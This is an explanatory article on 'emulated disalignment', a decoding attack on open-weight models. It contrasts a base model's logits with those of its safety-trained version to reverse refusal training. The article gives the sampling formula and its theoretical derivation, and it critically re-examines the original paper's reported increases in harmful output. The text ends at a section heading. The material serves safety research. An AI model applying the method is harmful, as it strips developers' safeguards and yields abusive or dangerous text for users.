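# Emulated disalignment: reversing safety training by contrasting a base model with its aligned version

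## What are base and aligned models, and what does it mean to contrast them?

Emulated disalignment (ED) is an attack on language models whose parameters anyone can download. The attacker runs two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after, and chooses each word by comparing their predictions and favoring words that safety training made less likely. This requires no training or changes to either model. The attack is hard to follow without some history of such model pairs and the arithmetic used to compare them, both of which have had mostly benign uses.

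### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "unicorn", which its models split into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", the models give "orn" a probability of close to 99%.

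The model's raw output is a list of scores called logits, one per token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, which form the model's output distribution. It raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit to get a weight for each token, then divides each weight by the sum of them all. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding to a logit multiplies that token's weight, a property every method in this field relies on. In the toy example, adding 1 to the middle logit multiplies its token's weight by e, and after the division the first two tokens tie at about 47% each.

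The model outputs only the distribution. Separate software then picks a token, appends it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This cycle repeats several hundred times for a response of a few hundred words. The software may always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least probable candidates. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one early choice can change the rest of the response.

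### From base model to aligned model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a chat model. Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing power. Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts an immense body of text well. The result is a base model, which post-training then refines. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. When the examples and judgements favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones, the result is an aligned model.

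A base model makes a poor assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found that base models often repeat the user's question or add more questions instead of answering. Base models also have little tendency to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base version responded harmfully to 68.6% of them and the aligned version to none.

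The evidence suggests that safety training does not remove a model's harmful knowledge. Lin and colleagues had the aligned Llama-2 answer 1,000 queries, then checked how the base model ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen at each position. The token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words of style and caution ("However", "cannot", "sorry"), while the two models tended to agree on the words that carried the facts of an answer. *Nudging* (2024) examined the same pattern in pairs from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo families, and found that the models disagreed most often where the base model gave no token a high probability.

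These percentages can overstate how similarly the two models behave. They are measured on text that the aligned model has already begun, which gives the base model a good opening to continue from. The models could also agree on nine tokens in ten and still behave in opposite ways, because a token where they differ may decide whether the response is an answer or a refusal.

Qi and colleagues studied that decision by measuring the KL divergence between aligned and base models, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Along a set of harmful answers, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. They also gave base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. With "I apologize, but I cannot" as the opening, the harmful share of the base Llama-2's responses dropped from 68.6%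 to 2.1%, and that of the base Gemma-7B, a Google model, from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had started, and safety training had mainly made them far more likely to start one.

Later work supports the general picture but complicates it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the refusals out of the company's gpt-oss model and its benchmark scores held up, so refusal training had not erased the abilities. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can bring a model to high performance on a task. The program was often megabytes or longer for a base model, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. On this account, pre-training makes high performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to achieve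 it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some newer models, including Gemma 3, the information available at the point of answering declined after post-training, although the model's internal representation of the text kept it.

Common safety training methods tend to affect only the first few tokens of a response, but safety training can reach further. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current practice as shallow, while *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a training method that keeps the model's divergence from its base model high throughout responses to safety-related prompts. In either case, safety training changes token probabilities, and anyone who can see both models' distributions can measure the change.

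### Who controls the sampling

Most people use a language model through its developer's servers. The developer's software samples the text and can filter requests and responses, and the user sees the finished text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. An open-weight model has parameters, or weights, that the developer has published for download. Anyone who downloads it can run it on their own machine, see the probability of every possible next token at each step, and decide how to use those probabilities.

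Filters offer little protection in that setting because they sit outside the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says anyone with the weights can "trivially disable or bypass" them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. Bengio and colleagues note that developers also cannot recall published weights, because copies remain even if hosting sites take a model down. The stakes rise as the available models improve, and the Singapore document puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

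ED differs from the better-known jailbreak in that it requires control of sampling. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes a prompt that leads an aligned model to produce what its training was meant to prevent. The attacker controls only the input, so the method can work on a hosted chatbot, and the developer can respond with a filter or an update. An attack on the output distribution, such as ED, needs no specially written prompt because it changes the probabilities the model computes before the software draws a token. A third method, further training on harmful examples, changes the model's weights and requires data and computing power, though sometimes very little of either.

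### Adding and subtracting output distributions

The idea of changing those probabilities with the help of another model predates ED by some years. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from drifting into abusive language. They trained an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that human raters had marked as toxic, and an "expert" on about 1.4 million that no rater had. At each step they took the logits of the original model, z, added those of the expert, z⁺, and subtracted those of the anti-expert, z⁻:

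new distribution = softmax[z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)]

The number α sets how strongly the contrast changes each token's weight. If the expert assigns a token twice the probability that the anti-expert does, the token's weight doubles when α is 1 and quadruples when α is 2. The method cut the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be toxic from 52% to about 13%.

Two side experiments in the same paper are relevant to later work. In one, the researchers replaced the expert with the original model, which reduces the formula to softmax[(1 + α)z − αz⁻]. The method then needs only a model to steer and a model to steer away from. Toxicity still fell, to 19%, but the text became markedly less fluent. In the other experiment, they steered sentiment using one model trained on positive film reviews and one trained on negative ones. From neutral prompts, GPT-2 alone produced positive text half the time.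 With α positive, the share rose to 94%. The arithmetic works the same way in either direction, desirable or not, so reversing the sign of α with the same two models lowered the share to 4%.

Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a different purpose, which was to keep longer passages of text coherent. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model from those of a large model in the same family. They reasoned that small models repeat themselves and drift more, so the difference should favour what the large model does better. Human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as those of a standard sampling method. Li and colleagues also found that raw differences can give high scores to implausible tokens and low scores to obvious ones. In one context, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under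 the large model, but it scored the highest contrast of all because its probability under the small model was far lower. The "orn" of "unicorn" scored almost nothing because it was nearly certain under both models. Li and colleagues therefore applied the contrast only to tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token.

The same model can supply both sides of the subtraction. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) ran one model with and without a document in its input and amplified the difference. They wanted to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes claims that the source does not support. Given a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that the country had won only two World Cups, as its older training data implied. Their method, context-aware decoding, gives the document more weight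 by subtracting the answer that the model would give from memory. On a test in which the document deliberately contradicts well-known facts, the method raised the rate at which the largest LLaMA model they tried followed the document from 9.6% to 37.7%. Researchers were still refining the method in 2026, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*.

Proxy-tuning came closest to ED because it used the same kind of pair, a base model and its aligned version. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted to give a large model the benefits of post-training without the expense. They subtracted the logits of a small base Llama-2 from those of its aligned version, then added the difference to the logits of a base model ten times the size. The models have to share a vocabulary because the subtraction goes token by token. (A closely related method, emulated fine-tuning,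 supplies the theory behind ED. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) described it in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*.) Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, adding the difference closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its aligned version. The gains were uneven. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the aligned model, while the toxic share of responses on a test of hateful language fell from 67.4% to zero. At least on that test, the difference between a small aligned model and its base carried the effect of safety training in a form that could be added to another model, and the difference can also be subtracted.

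*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ED, which performs that subtraction. A team led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory released the method in February 2024 and published the final version at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting that August. ED starts from a base model and pushes its output distribution away from that of its aligned version. It uses the version of the DExperts formula that has no expert, with the aligned model in place of the toxic one. The team's base models include some that developers had trained to follow instructions but not to be safe. Since base models often comply with harmful requests anyway, the team presented ED as a way to make them more harmful, not just a way to get past an aligned model's refusals. They claimed that ED imitates the result of training a model to be unsafe, that it roughly doubled the harmfulness of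 the base models in their tests, and that more thorough safety training gives an attacker more to reverse. They concluded that the field should reconsider open access to language models, including those that have been through safety training.

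## How does reversing the difference imitate harmful training?

The claim that ED imitates harmful training is based on an equation linking a base model, the aligned model trained from it, and the reward that the training maximises. Anyone with both models can use the equation to calculate the reward, reverse its sign, and calculate how a model trained on the reversed reward would behave, without training one. The derivation is exact for whole responses, but ED generates text one token at a time, so in practice it only approximates that model's behaviour.

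### Training for reward, with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually begin by fitting a reward model, which gives response y to query x a score r(x, y). They fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well.

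A high score is a poor target on its own, because bad text can earn one. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise articles and rewarded it only for keeping its summaries within a set range of lengths. A model can satisfy that reward by copying the article and stopping at the right point, and the quality of the summaries did fall as the length reward rose. Developers guard against this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then aims to maximise

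average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the model in training, π_base is the model it started from, and the average runs over the responses that π produces. The KL divergence is itself an average over those responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_base(y|x). The penalty is therefore high when the model mostly produces responses that the base model would rarely have given. The number β sets how much weight the penalty carries against the reward.

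This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula weights each possible response by multiplying the probability the base model gives it by e raised to the power r/β, where r is the response's reward. It then divides each weight by Z(x), the sum of all the weights, so that the resulting probabilities add up to one. Raising a response's reward by β multiplies its weight by e. This resembles the softmax but covers every possible response instead of every possible next token.

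Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the proof, which is short. If one solves the equation for r and substitutes the result into the training objective, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, so training can only improve the second. Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the best π is the one that brings it to zero, which is π\*.

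The solution is the best of all possible distributions. Real training adjusts the parameters of one particular network for a limited time, so it may not reach that optimum. Computing Z(x) is also infeasible in practice because it is a sum over every response the model could write.

### Recovering the reward from the two models

The same equation works backwards. Suppose the aligned model is the solution, and solve for the reward:

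r(x, y) = β × [log π_align(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The part in square brackets is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Anyone who can run both models can compute the reward for any response, because the models output the log-probabilities directly.

The term with Z(x) can be ignored because it depends only on the query, so it changes the reward of every response to that query by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two rewards differing only in this way lead to the same trained model, because the extra factor multiplies every weight equally and cancels in the division. People's choices between two responses to one query don't depend on the term either, since only the difference between the two rewards matters.

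Rafailov and colleagues put this result to constructive use in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. DPO adjusts the language model so that its implicit reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair than for the rejected one. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing reinforcement learning methods at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, which indicates that the log-probability difference can serve as a reward.

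Developers have trained many aligned models in other ways, with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a mixture. In their work on emulated fine-tuning, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to these models by treating any fine-tuned model as the solution to a penalised reward problem. The reward is the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability divided by the base model's. The fine-tuned model is optimal for this reward because multiplying the base model's probability by that ratio gives back the fine-tuned model's probability.

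Because of this generality, an attacker does not need to know how the developer trained the model. But the equation holds for any two models that give every response some probability, including a base model and a version fine-tuned on cooking. The algebra therefore cannot show that the implicit reward has anything to do with safety, which has to be established by measurement.

Zhou and colleagues simplify the notation by absorbing β into the reward, and the rest of this section does the same. The implicit reward then grows when the developer rewards safe behaviour more heavily or penalises change from the base model less. Either way, the two models end up further apart, so the attack has a larger difference to reverse. This is why the team ran separate experiments on stronger alignment.

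### What the implicit reward measures

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the implicit reward penalises harm. They took harmful queries from a public dataset in which people had compared two responses to each query, and counted the preferred response as safe and the rejected one as harmful. They computed the implicit reward of both responses under each of their four pairs of models. In all four, safe responses tended to score higher than harmful ones.

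The result supports the method, with some limits. The published plots cover only the bottom 15% of the scores. These are the scores that matter to an attack that minimises the reward, but the plots don't show how well the reward separates more typical responses. The labels also record only which of two responses people judged better, so the better one may still be unsafe and the worse one may be harmless.

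The implicit reward also reflects everything else that post-training changed. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small base model gave high probability to a year as well as to two cities, while the fine-tuned version gave high probability only to places. The difference between the two models here encodes an instruction-following habit, answering the question the user asked. Reversing the sign of that difference would favour the year, which is useless as an answer but not dangerous.

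Their larger experiments suggest that factual knowledge comes largely from the base model, while the difference mostly affects behaviour. As in proxy-tuning, they combined a small pair's implicit reward with a large base model, and had GPT-4 judge the responses to questions from two public collections. This closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small fine-tuned model and a large one. Combining a small base model with a large pair's implicit reward mostly improved helpfulness. Reversing the difference in ED should therefore damage helpfulness but leave much of the base model's knowledge in place.

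Zhou and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that minimising the reward on harmless queries should mainly make the responses less helpful. Their experiments nevertheless produced harmful responses to harmless queries too. They attribute this to an instruction to behave maliciously, which they had given the base model but which is not part of the derivation. The base model sometimes began its response to an innocent question with harmful words, and both models then continued the harmful text.

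Only the base model received the instruction, so the difference between the two models reflected the instruction as well as the safety training. The sampling formula is the same, but it no longer reverses only the effect of post-training.

Developers can get a purer safety reward by training for safety separately. Mitchell and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model with DPO, one on comparisons about helpfulness and the other on comparisons about harmlessness. By mixing the two implicit rewards in different proportions, they could smoothly trade helpfulness against harmlessness. A released chat model has usually been trained for both, so its difference from the base model reflects both. The contrast should isolate safety better when the base model has already learned to follow instructions, because less of the difference then concerns format and helpfulness.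 One of the four pairs that Zhou and colleagues tested had such a base model.

### Reversing the sign

Ordinary alignment maximises the implicit reward, minus the penalty. What Zhou and colleagues call disalignment minimises the reward under the same kind of penalty. It maximises

average of −α × r(x, y) − KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r is now the implicit reward and the contrast strength α sets how much lowering it counts against staying close to the base model. An attacker could pursue this objective by actually training a model, which is direct disalignment. But it has the same form as the original problem, so the same exact solution applies. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", the solution is

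π_ED(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(−α × [log π_align(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)])

which simplifies to

π_ED(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1+α) / π_align(y|x)^α

This is the ED formula, which gives the base model unchanged when α is 0. A response that has the same probability under both models keeps its original weight. If safety training made a response ten times less likely, the formula multiplies its weight by 10 when α is 1 and by 100 when α is 2. The query-only term drops out again because it affects all responses to a query equally.

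Here, "harmful training" means training a base model to minimise the implicit reward while staying close to where it started. The formula gives the ideal result of that training. It does not imitate fine-tuning on harmful examples, which would teach whatever those examples contain. Reversing the difference produces a harmful model if the implicit reward captures safety well, but a rude and badly formatted one if the reward mostly captures politeness and formatting.

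The formula also belongs to a wider family. Liu, Guo and colleagues proved that aligned models trained with different penalties are all versions of

π_base(y|x) × [π_align(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]^λ

provided that training reaches the optimum each time. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. Setting it to 2 gives the model that training would have produced with half the penalty. They wanted to find the best penalty without retraining a model for each candidate, and they explored λ from zero upwards. ED uses the negative side of the same scale, with λ = −α.

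Values of λ between 0 and 1 interpolate between the base and aligned models. Values outside that range extrapolate, which assumes that the change from base to aligned model can continue in the same direction or be reversed past the base model. ED extrapolates for every α above zero.

### A single step with three options

An invented example shows why the attack works and why it eventually fails. Suppose the next step of a response to a harmful request can only be a refusal, an answer, or garble (broken or irrelevant text). The base model usually answers and sometimes produces garble. After safety training, the model usually refuses and rarely answers or produces garble.

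| | Refusal | Answer | Garble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Aligned model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Implicit reward | 1.10 | −1.90 | −2.30 |
| ED, α = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| ED, α = 2 | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| ED, α = 4 | under 0.001 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The row for α = 2 comes from multiplying each base probability by the square of its ratio to the aligned probability. This gives 0.30 × (0.30/0.90)², or about 0.03, for the refusal; 0.60 × (0.60/0.09)², or about 26.7, for the answer; and 0.10 × (0.10/0.01)², or 10, for garble. Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the table.

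Most of the harmful effect appears at a modest α of 0.5, where the chance of a refusal falls from 30% to 8% and the chance of an answer rises from 60% to 76%. The combination is more likely to answer than the base model alone, even though the aligned model almost never answers. This happens because comparing the two models identifies refusal as the outcome to avoid, since it is the only one that safety training made more likely.

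Raising α further increases the answer's share only slightly before reducing it. The share peaks at just under 79% when α is about 0.9. By then refusals have almost disappeared, and nearly all the remaining probability is on garble. Safety training had cut the answer to 15% of its original probability and garble to 10%, so garble has the lower implicit reward. Each increase of 1 in α therefore multiplies garble's weight relative to the answer's by 1.5. The answer is six times as likely as garble when α is 0, but the two are equally likely when α reaches about 4.4. As α grows further, the base model's own probabilities matter less, and the outcome with the largest ratio of base to aligned probability dominates, however unlikely it was originally.

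Over-optimisation happens because minimising the implicit reward encourages other bad output as well as harm. A well-trained chat model rarely gives dangerous answers, but it also rarely writes nonsense, switches topic without reason or repeats itself, so the implicit reward is low for all of these. Zhou and colleagues found that harmful rates typically rose and then fell as α increased, and at high values of α their samples degenerated into repetition and strings of meaningless characters. They compare this to a familiar problem in ordinary training, where a model optimised too hard for an imperfect reward scores higher while its output gets worse.

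The problem is worse with real vocabularies than in the toy example because they contain tens of thousands of tokens. Most of these make no sense at any given point in a text, and any of them can score highly, as "NetMessage" did in contrastive decoding. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about emulated fine-tuning and tested a safeguard that left the weights of unlikely tokens unchanged. The safeguard helped little, with factual errors per response falling from 0.300 to 0.289 at the mildest setting and rising to about 0.35 at the two stricter ones. But their method applied the contrast only at a strength of one, and the problem gets worse as the strength increases.

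Pushing too far in the direction of alignment also degrades the text. Liu, Guo and colleagues show one sample at λ = 10 with words run together and another at λ = 5 with stray characters mid-sentence. The reverse direction may be more fragile, because a λ above 1 moves the output towards what a fluent model would write, whereas ED moves it away from such a model and relies on the base model alone to keep the text readable. *DExperts* likewise lost fluency without its expert.

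### From whole responses to single tokens

Everything so far applies to probabilities of whole responses, and for those the ED formula is an exact consequence of the assumptions. But no one can list every possible response in order to weight them all. Zhou and colleagues therefore adopt a shortcut from emulated fine-tuning and apply the formula separately at each token. In terms of the logits z, the distribution for the next token is

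softmax[(1 + α)z_base − αz_align]

Applying the formula at every token gives a different distribution from applying it once to the whole response. Multiplying the contrasts at each token gives the contrast for the whole response, but multiplying the divisors that make each token's probabilities add up to one does not give the divisor for the whole response. *Power-SMC* (2026) identifies the same cause in a related setting, where token-level sampling normalises at every step but the whole-sequence distribution is normalised only once, over complete sequences.

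For example, suppose a response begins with token A or token B, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After A, the base model continues harmfully or safely with probability 0.5 each, while the aligned model continues harmfully with probability 0.05 and safely with probability 0.95. After B, the two models' probabilities are identical. Let α be 1, so that a response's weight is its squared base probability divided by its aligned probability.

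The exact method gives "A, then harmful" a weight of 0.25²/0.025, or 2.5, because the response has a base probability of 0.25 and an aligned probability of 0.025. "A, then safe" has a weight of 0.25²/0.475, or about 0.13. The responses that begin with B keep their base probabilities as weights, which add up to 0.5. The total weight is about 3.13, of which responses beginning with A make up 2.63, so the exact method chooses A with probability 0.84.

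The token-by-token method starts by comparing the models on the first token alone. They agree there, so it has no difference to reverse and chooses A with probability 0.5. After A, it reverses the large difference at the next token and continues harmfully 95% of the time. The other half of responses start with B. If none of those are harmful, the token-by-token method produces harmful text in about 48% of responses, compared with 80% for the exact method and 25% for the base model.

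Writing the exact method token by token requires an extra factor for each candidate token, equal to the sum of the ED weights of all possible continuations. In the example, this factor is about 5.26 after A and exactly 1 after B. It is never less than 1, and it grows the more the two models differ over the rest of the response. The exact method therefore favours openings that lead to continuations on which safety training had a large effect, even when the opening itself looks innocuous. The practical version of ED omits this factor.

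Researchers have studied the omission closely in work on reasoning, where they try to make a single model's likeliest responses likelier still by raising its probabilities to a power. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) describe the belief that doing this token by token gives the same result as a common misconception. In their example, the token "a" has one possible continuation, with a weight of 0.40, and "b" has two, each with a weight of 0.25. Squaring the weight of each whole sequence and then adding the results for each token favours "a", by 0.160 to 0.125. Squaring at the first token adds the weights of the continuations before squaring, which favours "b", by 0.250 to 0.160.

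Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the missing factor for this one-model problem and showed that the exact and token-level versions agree at the last token, because no tokens follow it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, related the gap between any two candidate tokens to how widely the possible continuations of each are spread. They concluded that token-level methods that use little compute cannot reproduce the whole-sequence distribution without information about later tokens. These theorems concern powers of a single model, while ED divides a power of one model by a power of another, but the same algebra produces the factor.

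In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-2 to name a favourite physicist and, separately, a favourite author, then multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much weight to bland completions such as "a great guy", whose every word is plausible under both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Scores for whole strings had a correlation of 0.958 with scores from a prompt that asked directly for someone who was both, compared with 0.090 for token-by-token scores.

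More faithful sampling is possible but takes much more computation. Karan and Du's method repeatedly regenerates parts of a response and accepts or rejects each revision. Ji and colleagues report that this takes about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on a mathematics benchmark. Their own method is faster, but it still has to generate trial continuations for several candidate tokens at each step. The token-level version of ED needs neither revisions nor trial continuations, so it runs much like ordinary text generation.

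### How much the approximation matters

Zhou and colleagues describe the token-level version as having "a loosely bounded regret", meaning there is some theoretical limit on how much worse it can be than the exact solution. They cite *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, in which Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained one robot control policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle, then combined them without further training. The combined policy stacked the blocks while avoiding the obstacle in all ten trials. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle in all ten of its trials, but still stacked the blocks in three.

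The guarantee from Haarnoja and colleagues gives ED only weak support. They proved it for the average of two rewards, which suits a task that requires both stacking and avoidance, but ED subtracts one model's preferences from another's. They also say the bound is likely "quite loose". It gets looser as the two policies disagree more, which is the case of interest for ED.

Experiments offer better evidence, though much of it concerns positive values of λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues compared the token-level method with models they had retrained at the corresponding penalties. In the task that rewarded length, both approaches earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar lengths. They also trained models to summarise online posts, using a reward based on human preferences, and had a strong language model judge the results on 1,000 posts. The token-level method again matched the retrained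 models closely, including at values of λ above 1. This makes it plausible that the approximation is good enough at moderate negative values too, but they did not test any. The relevant evidence for negative values is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of ED with direct disalignment.

The size of the error should also depend on where in a response the two models diverge. The example with A and B is hard for ED because the models diverge only after an innocent-looking choice. If they diverge at the first token, where a response becomes an answer or a refusal, the token-level method can act on the difference immediately. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful queries, falling to about 0.5 later on. That pattern favours ED but does not remove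 the error, because small differences can add up over several hundred tokens, and training that changes later parts of a response would make the missing factor more important.

The same study used the difference as a safeguard. Its researchers penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, which kept the two models' predictions further apart later in the response. ED uses the same calculation with the opposite sign.

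### The cost of running two models

ED needs both models at every step. Liu, Guo and colleagues estimate that combining two models this way doubles the decoding time and memory of ordinary generation, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives the same estimate. Emulated fine-tuning across different sizes needs three models per token, one large and two small. ED needs two because the base model serves as both the starting point and one side of the comparison. The extra computation recurs with every response, whereas someone who trains a harmful model does the training once and can then run the model with the usual time and memory.

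## How much more harmful were the outputs in the original experiments?

In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that automatic classifiers flagged ED's responses as harmful 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as those of a base model instructed to be malicious, depending on the model family. On average, about half of the increase also appeared when the team contrasted the base model with itself under two different instructions, without the aligned model. The classifiers measured whether text was objectionable, and much of the published text is abuse that would not help anyone carry out a crime.

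### The models, queries and classifiers

The team tested four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. They paired Llama-1 with Vicuna, a chat model that other developers had fine-tuned from it to imitate ChatGPT, and paired Llama-2 and Mistral with their official chat versions. Meta had optimised Llama-2's chat version for safety as well as helpfulness, while Mistral's relied on instructions placed before a conversation to reinforce its safety.

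The fourth pair was Alpaca and Beaver. Alpaca is Llama-1 fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations of following instructions, so it is not a base model in the usual sense. It could still serve as one here because its developers had not trained it for safety. Beaver is Alpaca after reinforcement learning for safety.

The queries came from three public datasets: Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which paid workers conversed with a language model; ToxicChat, which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built from questions people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna; and a set OpenAI published for evaluating content moderation. From each, the team randomly drew 200 queries labelled safe and 200 labelled harmful, using the datasets' own labels, for a total of 1,200.

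Two classifiers evaluated the responses, which could be up to 256 tokens long. OpenAI's moderation tool classified each response without its query. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta researchers introduced in *Llama Guard* (2023), classified each response in the context of its query, using a list of risk categories. The harmful rate is the percentage of responses that a classifier flagged. Each method had 48 harmful rates, one for each combination of four families, three collections, two kinds of query and two classifiers.

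The published version of the paper describes each rate as an average over five runs with different random seeds, but the first version, which Zhou and colleagues released in February 2024, gives the same figures as averages over three runs. The figures fit three runs better. With 200 queries, an average over three runs must be a multiple of one-sixth of a percentage point, and 94 of the 96 rates for ED and the prompted base models fit that pattern after rounding. The discrepancy hardly matters for averages over all 1,200 queries, but a gap of a point or two within one subset could easily be chance.

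### What the team compared

For ED, the base model's malicious instruction described an assistant that spreads hatred and violence, while the aligned model received its ordinary default instructions.

The simplest baseline gave the base model the malicious instruction with no contrast, which is ED with α set to zero. Another gave the malicious instruction to the aligned model. The most informative baseline was same-model contrast, which the paper calls ED-Base. It applies the ED formula to the base model alone, contrasting its predictions under the malicious instruction with its predictions under an instruction to be helpful and harmless. This method resembles context-aware decoding. Any harm it produces cannot come from reversing safety training, because the base model has had none.

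The main experiments tested ED only on base models given the malicious instruction. They therefore measure what ED adds to a model already told to misbehave, but don't show how far reversing the safety training would go by itself.

### Did ED double the harmful rate?

The table gives harmful rates in percent, averaged over all three collections, both kinds of query and both classifiers. The last column divides the rate for ED by the rate for the prompted base model.

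| Family | Aligned model, malicious instruction | Base model, malicious instruction | Same-model contrast | ED | ED ÷ base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 2.1 |

Across the four model families, emulated disalignment (ED) raised the mean rate of harmful outputs from 20.9% to 38.4%, or 1.8 times the original rate. The paper's abstract says ED "doubles the harmfulness of pre-trained models", but the rate doubled only for Alpaca.

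The team suggest that their figures may understate what ED can do, because they barely tuned α. Early in the project they chose one value per model family by trial and error, using fewer than 50 harmful queries of their own, and kept it for every collection. Another of their experiments, mainly about mixing models from different families, used a single α throughout and gives some support to this. The Llama-2 pair reached 42.2%, just under double its base model's rate, while the Alpaca pair, with a lower α than before, reached only 47.0%, or 1.7 times its base model's rate. With a favourable α, then, ED roughly doubles the base model's rate on these tests, though most of the main results are better described as an increase of two-thirds or more.

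The averages also combine two very different results. Averaging the published rates separately for each kind of query gives the following percentages.

| Family | Harmful queries: base model | Harmful queries: ED | Safe queries: base model | Safe queries: ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 31.7 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2 | 32.1 | 45.8 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| Mistral | 27.1 | 38.1 | 3.5 | 15.8 |
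| Alpaca | 42.0 | 62.2 | 12.8 | 53.0 |

On harmful queries, ED raised the rate of harmful outputs by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. On safe queries the factor was 2.7 to 4.6, partly because the rates started so low. Safe queries also accounted for more than half of the percentage-point increase in every model family, from 53% for Mistral to 67% for Alpaca. The experiment chose to weight both kinds of query equally in the overall average, which doesn't reflect how people use chatbots. In ToxicChat, for example, only about 7% of the queries were toxic. Someone who wants harmful material will presumably ask for it, so the smaller factor is the relevant one for that person.

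### Why safe queries produced flagged responses

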